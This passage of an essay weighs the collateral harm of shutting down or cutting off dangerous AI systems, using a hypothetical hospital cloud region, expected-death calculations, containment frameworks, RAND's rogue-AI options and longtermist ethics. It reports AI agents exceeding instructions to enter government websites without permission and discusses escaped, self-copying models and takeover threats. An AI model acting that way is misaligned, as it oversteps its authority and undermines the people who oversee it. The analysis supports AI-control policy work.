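| Withdraw both models from everyone | All of it | The public and the security partners |

On that assumption, withdrawing both models fails at the third step. It does more harm than withdrawing Fable 5 alone and gives no extra protection, because Mythos 5's users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so they had no need to get around Fable 5's. The nationality rule was also a poor fit for the danger, since it cut off a Canadian engineer fixing hospital software but left an American criminal with full access.

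The government may also have been worried about Mythos 5, and if so, withdrawing it would have provided some protection. But the jailbreak of Fable 5 was no evidence that Mythos 5's partners were misusing that model, so the government would have needed a separate reason, which it didn't publish.

The filter that eventually solved the problem was the least harmful measure, but Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested it in 90 minutes. So the case for the withdrawal depends on whether the danger was too urgent to wait for that filter, or at least to rely on stricter versions of the existing filters for a few days. Anthropic had already set the existing filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and could presumably have made them stricter.

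Later tests suggest the urgency was low. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the models it named included other companies' products, so the government could have checked the claim itself. Anthropic had already made much the same claim about the weaknesses on the evening of the order.

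It would be unfair to judge officials by those later results, which they didn't have on June 12. Withdrawing Fable 5 for a few days while experts looked at the Amazon report would have been defensible. Withdrawing it for nineteen days is much harder to justify, and so is cutting off the security partners for two weeks. The government itself seems to have found the narrower measure, since it let some of those partners back in before Anthropic restored Fable 5.

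Anthropic's own decision is easier to defend. It had to obey the order immediately and could not sort its users by nationality, so it had few alternatives. It might have kept Mythos 5 running for a few partners who could vouch for each employee's nationality, although Gloster warned that excluding foreign colleagues would split security teams. It could also have built a way to verify users before the order came, but it had little reason to expect such an order.

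The harm was fairly mild. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and those who had could go back to Anthropic's older models. The mildness of the harm makes the withdrawal easier to forgive but doesn't show that it was necessary.

Restoring Mythos 5 to infrastructure companies early was a reasonable exemption, because the danger was misuse by outsiders and those companies were among the least likely to misuse it. The exemption would be a bad precedent for cases involving loss of control. If people feared that the model might copy itself or attack the systems around it, the companies that run power grids should be among the first to stop using it.

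### What the law requires

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), a California bill, would have required developers to consider bystanders before shutting down a model. It initially covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, along with some modified versions of them. Developers would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every version under their control. When doing so, they would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined broadly enough to include systems whose failure would seriously damage public health.

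This requirement is weaker than the necessity condition, because a developer could have considered the hospitals, decided that they didn't matter much, and still complied. The clause did mention shutting down particular versions of a model, which suggests that the drafters expected developers to think about each version separately. A developer might then have stopped most versions and spared one that hospitals used. The bill also required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would order a full shutdown, so they could have done some of the weighing calmly.

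The clause covered harm from stopping the model, so it would have protected patients whose hospital used that model but not patients whose hospital only rented servers in the same building. California's governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Plural Policy. Exactly a year later, he signed a different law on frontier AI, which *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents mainly as a transparency measure.

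The European Union's AI Act deals with the problem through design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to ensure that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

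What counts as a safe state depends on the job. A factory robot is usually safe when stopped, but a ventilator is not. For dosage software, a safe halt might mean leaving the last confirmed doses on the screen and telling the pharmacist to take over. A blank screen in the middle of a ward round would not be safe. A provider who takes this seriously has to plan how the patient will be cared for after the button is pressed.

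Article 14 therefore makes later shutdowns less harmful, but it gives no rule for choosing between them. It also concerns hospital staff stopping their own system in an orderly way. If responders outside the hospital suddenly cut off the whole cloud region, the software may be unable to run its safe-halt procedure, and the hospital's ordinary record system need not have one.

### Stopping a model before people rely on it

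OpenAI stopped some of its own systems several times in 2026, and the harm to outsiders was small. After the Hugging Face intrusion and the restrictions that followed, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18. Anthropic also paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

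In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and got into government websites without permission. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives October 1 as the end of that pause.

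These pauses easily passed the necessity test because they did so little collateral harm. OpenAI's researchers lost time and the company lost money, but no outside service, such as a pharmacy, depended on a half-trained model. When a broad measure does hardly any harm to bystanders, a narrower one can't spare them much, so even a modest gain in protection justifies the broad one.

OpenAI still narrowed its pauses over time. After the July intrusion, it soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then checked whether each piece of work could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. This was close to an exemption, and it was sensible because stopping safety research for longer than necessary would have delayed the safeguards the company was waiting for.

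OpenAI's monitoring rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep going. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

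The 30-minute rule is a good default for research, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing. In a cloud region that serves many hospitals, the rule would cut off wards whenever an alarm took more than 30 minutes to investigate. The doubt would harm patients, who have no way to resolve it.

OpenAI has also made its research systems quicker to stop. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the safety measures the company published in November. Training now runs offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

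Narrow measures are more useful when they are fast, because responders who can stop one job in under a minute have less reason to shut down the building. But stopping the job can't recall commands the model has already sent. Training the model offline matters more for bystanders, because nobody has a reason to cut off a hospital's network if the model has never been connected to it.

The easiest time to stop a model is before its release. On September 28 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers had to wait, but nobody had to replace a system already in use. If OpenAI had released the model and discovered the same fault a year later, hospitals might have come to rely on it in their wards,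 and the company would have needed fallbacks and exemptions to avoid harming patients when it stopped the model.

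## Comparing the harm prevented with the harm done

The operators of the invented cloud region have estimates of how many patients each measure would kill and how much of the danger it would remove. To choose between the measures, they also need to know how likely the danger is.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the number of people who die if it is real and nobody acts, e the share of the danger that a measure removes, and C the number of people the measure kills. The expected number of deaths under that measure is

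C + p(1 − e)L

The expected harm from trying to stop the AI system has two parts. The first is the collateral harm, which happens whether or not the system is dangerous. The second is the harm the system would still do if it is dangerous, multiplied by the probability that it is.

### The invented case with a probability

If L is 10,000, leaving the region running leads to 10,000p expected deaths. Exempting the medical and logistics lanes leads to 1 + 2,000p, and the full cut-off leads to 6 + 500p.

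| Probability that the danger is real | Leave it running | Exempt the lanes | Full cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.2 | 6.05 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 21 | 11 |

Leaving the region running and exempting the lanes have the same expected harm when 10,000p = 1 + 2,000p, so p is one in 8,000, or 0.0125%. Exempting the lanes and cutting off everything have the same expected harm when 1 + 2,000p = 6 + 500p, so p is one in 300, or about 0.33%. The operators should therefore leave the region running if p is below 0.0125%, exempt the lanes if p is between 0.0125% and about 0.33%, and cut off everything if p is higher.

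The second threshold is the extra deaths divided by the extra danger removed. Closing the lanes kills five more patients and removes another 15% of the 10,000 threatened deaths, which is 1,500. Five divided by 1,500 is one in 300, or about 0.33%. An operator who compared the full cut-off only with doing nothing would get a lower threshold, about 0.063%. At any probability between 0.063% and 0.33%, that operator would cut off everything and kill more people than necessary.

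A one-in-300 threshold for cutting off hospitals is less reckless than it may sound, because p is the probability of the whole disaster, and a disaster takes several steps. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the initial failure, its spread and the failure of the safeguards as separate claims, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Suppose the operators think there is a 10% chance that the model is copying itself, a 10% chance that an escaped copy would attempt something deadly, and a one-in-three chance that nobody else would stop it in time. Multiplying these gives 0.33%, or about one in 300, so operators at the threshold are already quite worried about the model. If they used the 10% chance of copying as p, they would exaggerate the danger thirtyfold.

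The operators only need a good idea of whether p is above or below a threshold, but the thresholds depend on estimates too. If the forty hospitals lost all their computers, the ransomware evidence suggests about 20 people would die instead of six. The full cut-off would then be better than the exemption only if p were above about 1.3%. If the danger threatened 1,000 people instead of 10,000, both thresholds would be ten times higher. If it threatened millions, they would be close to zero, even without counting future generations.

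The calculation also gives every death the same weight. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is ten times worse than failing to save a stranger can multiply C by ten. If p is 0.1%, the three options then score 10, 12 and 60.5, and the best choice is to leave the region running.

Both sides of the comparison can include harms other than death. A patient who survives a missed dose with kidney damage should count in C as some fraction of a death, and the operators would have to choose the fraction. On the other side, Sienicki and Sienicki describe an outcome in which people stay alive and even prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's future, a loss that a count of deaths would put at zero.

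### False alarms, delay and long outages

The value of p after an alarm depends heavily on how often the alarm goes off by mistake. Suppose a real danger of this size arises on one day in 100,000 and the alarm never misses it, but also goes off on one ordinary day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, about 100 alarms will be false and one real, so p is about 1% and the operators should cut off everything. If the alarm goes off by mistake ten times as often, p falls to 0.1% and they should exempt the lanes. Better monitoring would therefore change which measure is right even if the model were no safer.

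Even a correct shutdown policy will usually look like a mistake. Suppose there are 300 alarms, each with a one-in-300 chance of being real, and one of them is. If operators cut off everything each time, they will kill 1,800 patients, all but six of them during false alarms, and the real danger will kill another 500 people despite the shutdown. The total of 2,300 is far below the 10,000 who would have died if nobody had acted. But the public would see 299 deadly false alarms, and would probably end the policy well before the real one. An attacker who learned what triggers the alarm could also use it to shut down hospitals at will.

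Checking first would spare the patients if the alarm were false, but a real danger could spread in the meantime. Suppose that p is 0.1%, that an hour's check would show for certain whether the danger was real, and that the operators would cut off everything only if it was. If the delay reduced the cut-off's effectiveness from 95% to 85%, the expected toll would be 1.5 deaths, half that of exempting the lanes immediately. If effectiveness fell to 55%, the toll would be 4.5 deaths, and exempting the lanes immediately would be better. The two options break even when the delay lowers effectiveness by about 25 percentage points. Real checks are less conclusive than this one, which makes waiting less attractive.

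The operators could also cut off the region during the check. Whether that is better depends on how many patients would die in the first hour of an outage, which is probably few. The figure of six deaths is based on an assumed length of outage, and the harm per day probably rises as an outage goes on. A ward can manage with paper records for a shift, but later supplies run low, staff tire, and postponed treatments become urgent.

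Once the region is off, the operators have to keep deciding whether to leave it off. The deaths so far are no reason to continue, because nothing can undo them. Another day offline helps only if that day's search finds and removes a hidden copy of the system. Suppose reconnecting with a copy still inside would kill 10,000 people. If another day offline kills two patients on average, it is worthwhile as long as the search has more than a 0.02% chance of success. If each day offline kills 20 by the third week, that chance must be more than 0.2%.

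Searches tend to find less as they go on, so at some point the operators should reconnect even though they can't be certain that the region is clean. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" while the checks continue. This would reduce the harm of waiting if a hospital could run its essential software in that mode.

### Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a measure

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, matches containment measures to the severity of an incident. It also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately resists human control, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to oversee.

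Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental incidents. These act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of escalating steps, with people at progressively higher levels authorising each one.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
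| 1 | Cutting networks and access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher describes Class 2 as accepting "catastrophic collateral damage to prevent existential outcome". That damage would affect food, water and medicine, so Gruetzemacher would reserve such measures for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future. They would also require approval at the highest political level and very high confidence that the threat is real. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for this class because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

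Gruetzemacher's rule that the threshold for each class should roughly match the damage that class would cause has two advantages. Officials can apply it in a crisis when they know very little, and it would rule out turning off a country's power to end an incident that was merely expensive.

But the rule leaves out probability. In the invented case, the full cut-off kills six patients, so any danger of more than about six deaths would meet the threshold. That is correct if the danger is certain and the cut-off removes all of it. If the danger has a probability of 0.1% and the cut-off removes 95% of it, the danger would have to exceed about 6,300 deaths before the cut-off would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused.

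For Class 2, requiring very high confidence fills this gap, since p is then close to 100%, but the requirement may be too strict. Suppose a shutdown would kill 100 million people and remove half of a danger that would otherwise kill 8 billion. The expected-harm comparison favours the shutdown once p passes 2.5%. At a p of 50%, expected deaths are 4 billion without the shutdown and 2.1 billion with it, yet officials who required near-certainty would still not order it.

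They might have good reasons to wait. Frightened people overestimate dangers, and an official who feels 50% sure of an unprecedented catastrophe should perhaps be much less sure. They may also think it wrong to kill 100 million people to prevent a catastrophe that has an even chance of happening. But those reasons come from outside the comparison of damage with damage, and anyone who relies on them should say so, because in this example waiting adds almost 2 billion expected deaths.

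The rule also leaves out effectiveness. Two measures that do the same damage fall under the same threshold, even if one would remove 90% of the danger and the other 10%. Gruetzemacher recognizes the problem and warns that Class 1 measures work only if the authorities can reach the equipment the AI system depends on. If a sophisticated system had moved to ordinary consumer devices, shutting down a cloud region would do just as much damage but remove little of the danger. It would be better to set the threshold by the damage a measure would *prevent*.

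The rule works least well for dangers that grow quickly. Gruetzemacher writes of acting once "societal damage" exceeds the threshold, which could mean the damage so far or the damage to come. If it means the damage so far, officials would have to wait until an incident had killed about as many people as the measure would. If a Class 2 shutdown would kill 100 million people and deaths from the incident were doubling every day, officials could act only once 100 million had died, about six days before everyone was dead. If the system did no harm until it was ready to harm everyone, they could never act in time.

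The second reading is much better, and it fits Gruetzemacher's statement elsewhere that the *threat* must exceed the near-certain harm from the shutdown. But it still requires officials to estimate a probability.

Operators will often have to estimate p, the probability that the alarm is real, when the evidence is weakest. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system has escaped in which it still depends on machines that responders can identify. A cut-off is most effective then, but the signs of an escape may be faint. Suppose that, in the invented case, p is 2% at that stage and the full cut-off removes 95% of the danger. Acting immediately leads to 16 expected deaths. If the operators wait for proof, and the cut-off removes only 40% of the danger by the time they have it, there are about 120 expected deaths. When a danger grows quickly, waiting for certainty can therefore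 lead to more expected deaths than acting immediately, even if the alarm is probably false.

Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may not come quickly, and suggests that Class 2 may be more reasonable as a final measure. Standing instructions may also be needed to carry it out by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Losing contact would then count as confirmation, but an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut communications. Such instructions would therefore bring back the risk of false alarms in the class where a false alarm does the most harm.

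The length of the outage also complicates the rule. Gruetzemacher accepts that a measure may do much more damage if the threat takes a long time to eliminate. A Class 1 shutdown that lasts for months could do as much damage as a short Class 2 shutdown, and officials who approved it under the lower threshold would need to justify it again.

### Measures that might do more harm than the AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, examines three extreme responses to a hostile AI system that has spread around the world. They are a global internet shutdown, high-altitude nuclear explosions that damage electronics on the ground, and specialised AI tools that compete with the hostile system or hunt it down. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short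 notice.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, mostly because of doubts about whether they would work. Vermeer reaches this conclusion even while assuming that officials have already found the danger to be likely, imminent and catastrophic, which might seem to make almost any collateral harm acceptable.

An internet shutdown would probably be incomplete. At best it would hinder the system without removing it, and people would then have to coordinate the removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and infrastructure control. The harm would depend on which functions failed and for how long. The AI tools would do less collateral damage and seem to Vermeer relatively more likely to work, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

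Vermeer writes that people considering the nuclear option would need to be sure "that the cure was not worse than the disease", meaning that the attack must damage the AI system's ability to threaten people more than it damages people's ability to keep fighting it. If the system survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have to fight it after wrecking their own computers, communications and power supplies. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

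This test differs from asking whether the measure would kill fewer people than the AI system. If the attack weakened people more than it weakened the AI system, it would increase the danger, and e would be negative. High stakes usually strengthen the case for a measure, but here the case against the attack would grow stronger as the number of people threatened by the AI system rose. An official who defends a measure by saying that everyone will die otherwise therefore also needs evidence that it would probably help.

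Vermeer also concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, and that preventing one is extremely important because the remedies are so poor. The analysis is preliminary and doesn't estimate deaths. Gruetzemacher reviewed the paper before publication and builds on it, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

Vermeer's doubts also don't apply to smaller measures. Vermeer deliberately excludes local options, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better whenever responders can identify specific targets. The operators of the invented region can identify their targets, at least at first.

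### Preparing for shutdowns

The operators can do little about C once the alarm has gone off, but hospitals and governments can lower it beforehand. Suppose the forty hospitals rehearse working without the dosage software and keep two weeks of spare medicine, so that the full cut-off kills two patients instead of six. At a p of 0.1%, its expected toll falls from 6.5 to 2.5, which is below the exemption's 3. The full cut-off becomes the best option once p reaches about 0.067%, rather than 0.33%. The preparation saves patients, and it also saves people outside the hospitals because the operators no longer have to leave the lanes open.

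Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment measures, and would begin with food, medicine supply and power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their work. Resilience would also help in other disasters, and Gruetzemacher considers it politically easier than slowing AI development. In four runs of an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They too wanted resilient infrastructure in place before any such crisis.

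Gruetzemacher makes two further claims for resilience. The first is that leaders who expect the harm to be manageable will be more willing to order a shutdown when they need to. The second is that resilience can deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the system would have to plan for a shutdown that people might really carry out. The second claim is speculative because it requires a system that makes such plans, knows about the preparations and finds them convincing. Deterrence also wouldn't prevent accidents.

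The first claim is plausible, but it is also the main worry about resilience. Some increase in shutdowns is desirable, because a lower C justifies acting at a lower p. But officials could lower their threshold further than the fall in C justifies. At a p of 0.01%, the full cut-off in the prepared region leads to just over two expected deaths, while leaving the region running leads to one. If cut-offs that kill two patients each became four times as common only because they seemed to do little harm, they would kill eight people for every six who died before.

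Iran provides some evidence, although its government was trying to control its population rather than an AI system. Over more than a decade, the government built the National Information Network, a domestic network that can keep banks, government systems and approved services running while the global internet is cut off. Access Now's *Iran has built an internet for oppression. Here's why you should care* warned that governments may order shutdowns more often once they become less damaging. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) suggested that selective access might also let the government keep people offline for longer.

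Iran's internet shutdowns did get longer. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* reports that the nationwide shutdown in November 2019 lasted seven days and the one that began in February 2026 lasted about 88, the longest recorded in any country. This fits the warnings, but Iran was also at war in 2026, which gave its government another reason to keep the internet off. We can't separate the two causes by looking at Iran alone.

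It is also unclear how well the domestic network protected ordinary people. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), which covers the first week of the February shutdown, found minimal disruption to domestic services and a much smoother transition than in January. CircleID's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a commentary on Iran's 2026 shutdown, reports that the network "failed catastrophically", leaving pharmacies unable to verify prescriptions and hospitals without their cloud-based records. The two accounts may be compatible if the failures happened in January. Many harms remained even while approved services kept running. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes lost jobs and young people who lost their online incomes.

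C is the harm a shutdown does to the people it affects, but officials hold back because of the harm they would suffer themselves. Iran's network seems to have reduced the harm to officials much more reliably than the harm to the people affected. Preparations for containing an AI system could go wrong in the same way if ministries got dependable backups before clinics did.

Officials who rely on untested preparations may also underestimate the deaths a shutdown will cause. They might order it believing that a fallback has reduced the expected deaths from six to two, only for the fallback to fail during the shutdown. Hospitals should therefore rehearse with the main system actually switched off and count how many prescriptions they can still fill.

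Officials may order shutdowns too readily if they know hospitals are prepared for them. This is a good reason to monitor how often they do so, but it doesn't justify leaving hospitals vulnerable in the hope that officials will hesitate. Every shutdown that went ahead, including the justified ones, would then harm patients.

### Building data centres away from cities

Governments and companies can also affect C by choosing where to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends putting large AI data centres in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not put a city "into the crossfire". The paper compares this with the Cold War practice of placing missile silos far from major population centres.

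They are concerned with attacks by rival states. Their paper argues that powerful countries will deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, from covert hacking to strikes on data centres. The advice on siting is meant to help keep that deterrence stable, and it does not address a company or government that has to shut down its own system.

Distance reduces the harm from explosions and fires, so it would help if anyone ever had to destroy a data centre by force. It does very little to protect the patients in the invented case, whose hospital loses its dosage checks whether the servers are two miles away or five hundred. The harm to them depends on which other services run on those servers and whether the building shares a power supply with anyone else. Responders could cut the power to a remote data centre with its own power plant without affecting its neighbours,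 but if the data centre drew on a small town's grid, they might have to cut the local clinic's power too.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that rival states accept inspections and other forms of transparency, partly so that each can tell a dangerous AI project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. This would do more for these patients, because responders with that kind of information could draw a smaller containment boundary wherever the building stood.

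Remote siting, like other preparations, raises the worry that a government expecting few civilian deaths may be quicker to attack. For Hendrycks and colleagues this is partly an advantage, because they want the threat of sabotage to be credible. However, the technicians inside the building would be no safer far from a city.

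## How far catastrophic stakes change the answer

The danger in the invented case threatens 10,000 people, but a loss of control could threaten everyone alive and everyone who would otherwise have lived after them. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* calls this an existential risk, meaning a risk that intelligent life from Earth will end prematurely or that something will permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Compared with a loss that large, six patients may seem to count for almost nothing.

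### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and civilisation might last another billion years.

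To put a number on that future, Bostrom supposes that Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 lives. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8, or one in 100 million. Reducing existential risk by that much therefore saves, on average,

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or 100 million. This is the most conservative of Bostrom's estimates, because it leaves out people living in space and minds running on computers. Including them raises the total to at least 10^52 lives.

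The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that each life counts equally, no matter when the person lives or whether they exist yet. Many people doubt that we owe anything to people who may never exist, but leaving future lives out of the calculation does little to protect the patients, because eight billion people are already alive. The table uses the expected-harm comparison from the invented case and changes only the number of people threatened.

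| Who would die if the danger is real | Number | Full cut-off beats the exemption if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| The people in the invented case | 10,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 240 million |
| Everyone who could still live on Earth | 10^16 | 1 in 300 trillion |

Under the last row, a hospital inside the boundary would almost never have its lanes kept open. A much larger shutdown would be just as easy to justify. If turning off a continent's power killed 100 million people, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to offset those deaths.

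Better evidence would not help the hospital either. Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a disaster extremely unlikely, the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis may be much greater than the probability it gives. No monitoring system is reliable to one part in 300 trillion, so operators who used the last row would have to cut off any region running a capable model, even without an alarm.

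Bostrom proposes a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says that preventing existential catastrophe is clearly not the only moral end. He doesn't recommend harming people near a dangerous AI system to stop it.

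Maxipok might even favour keeping the hospital open. Bostrom thinks the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, good or bad, almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit. The indirect effect of killing people should likewise matter more than the direct harm. If six deaths in a false alarm led voters to abolish the power to shut systems down, the cut-off could leave humanity in more danger. This argument would protect the patients only weakly, though, because it depends on the public finding out.

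The astronomical value of reducing risk also depends on what happens after the present danger passes. A post on the blog Practical Ethics describes a model in which removing a fraction *f* of this century's existential risk is worth *fv/r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk in each century. If the risk is 20% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth only five centuries of life, because another catastrophe will probably follow soon. With ten billion lives in a century, Bostrom's risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about 2,500 lives instead of 100 million.

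So someone who is very pessimistic about the future has less reason to sacrifice patients for it, though most people would guess the opposite. The cap largely disappears if humanity can survive one dangerous period and then stay fairly safe for a very long time. Nobody knows whether it can, and the value of a small reduction in risk differs by a factor of 40,000 between these two estimates.

### What longtermists say about constraints

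In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They distinguish a claim about which options are best from a claim about what people ought to do. Mogensen explains in *Staking Our Future* that the first claim does not entail the second, because someone may believe that an act would have the best results and still think it wrong to violate a person's rights to bring them about.

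Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They then argue that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

Their main examples are how to spend money and which career to choose. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. A donor who gives to AI safety instead of malaria prevention may be making a mistake but isn't killing anybody, whereas an operator who cuts off a ward might be.

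In a footnote, they consider whether their view could justify atrocities, such as the executions of the French Revolution, if the long-term results were good enough. They think it could not, because something close to an absolute ban is much more plausible for such serious wrongs, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good.

That second reason is less reassuring when the goal is to contain an AI system, because operators of a cloud region may have no equally safe way to spare the hospital, whereas France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. The exemption in the invented case reduces protection by 15 percentage points. If 10^16 lives are at stake, that is a loss of more than a quadrillion lives in expectation, so the exemption doesn't achieve a "similar amount" of good. A tested fallback for the hospital could, because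 nothing would have to stay connected.

Strong longtermism therefore doesn't settle the hospital case. Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't apply if cutting off the hospital breaks a serious constraint. If it breaks only a minor one, or none, they would say the stakes justify cutting it off. The answer depends on whether cutting off a hospital harms its patients or only allows harm to come to them, which needs separate treatment.

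### Acting on tiny probabilities

Suppose operators followed the last row of the table, and each alarm had a one-in-100-trillion chance of being real. They would have to cut off the region every time. After a million alarms, they would have killed six million patients, and the chance that any alarm had been real would be one in 100 million.

Philosophers call a willingness to make such trades fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that any chance of a benefit, however small, is better than the certainty of any modest benefit, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Wilkinson admits that this view is very counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse.

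Part of the defence is that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson also describes a series of small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying that probability by 0.999999 again seems worthwhile too, if the number of lives saved rises enough. Each step looks like an excellent trade, but after about 28 million of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to refuse one of these steps, however many more lives it might save. Wilkinson accepts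 that some people will happily do so.

Someone might prefer saving six patients to taking a particular tiny chance of saving any number of people, however large. That person might also be unsure how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which nothing we do now can change. Wilkinson shows that, if this uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding the value of the past to both options can give the gamble at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total value, and a better chance of reaching some totals.

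It is very hard to deny that such an option is better, so the person should take the gamble now. But the person also knows that if historians ever worked out exactly what happened, the safe option would no longer be worse, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that maximising the average result makes sense over a very long run, but nobody lives long enough to make trillions of such bets. Wilkinson answers that many people make bets in moral decisions, so some will succeed. This answer is weak for containment, because the world will never have enough AI alarms for one-in-100-trillion bets to succeed, and the patients who die in the meantime don't benefit from a better average result.

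Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people's choices would then depend on how the possibilities are described. An AI system with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year has roughly a one-in-36-million chance of doing so today. With a one-in-a-million cut-off, operators would take the danger seriously if they assessed the risk for the whole year but ignore it if they assessed each day separately.

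Ignoring small probabilities may also fail to exclude the cases people worry about. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that in real decisions about existential risk, there is a sizeable chance of catastrophe whether or not we act, and our action shifts that chance only slightly. If a shutdown lowered the probability of catastrophe from 10.000001% to 10%, neither figure would be small enough to ignore.

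Tarsney concludes that strict opposition to fanaticism conflicts with very plausible principles of rational choice, including the principle that preferences shouldn't be circular. Tarsney suggests a middle position that doesn't require fanaticism, in which a rational person may have no settled preference between the sure benefit and the remote chance.

A more practical difficulty with acting on such small probabilities is that cutting off a region could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe too, by setting off a financial panic, disrupting monitoring for a worse AI system, or convincing a rival state that an attack had begun. At odds of one in 100 trillion, nobody can tell whether the cut-off makes extinction more or less likely, so even a committed fanatic would have little reason to order it.

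Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They tentatively conclude that the argument survives, partly because a whole society can change the chances of catastrophe by more than one in a million, which is the risk of death from cycling about 35 miles. The probabilities in a serious AI alarm may also be that large. If the alarm has a 1% chance of being real, operators can take it seriously without being fanatics. The harder question is whether that chance justifies killing patients. Wilkinson's arguments don't answer that question because they are about which prospect is better.

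### Constraints that give way

Some people think that no threat could justify killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) associates this absolutist view with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". According to McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011), others who accept moral constraints believe that avoiding a catastrophe can override them.

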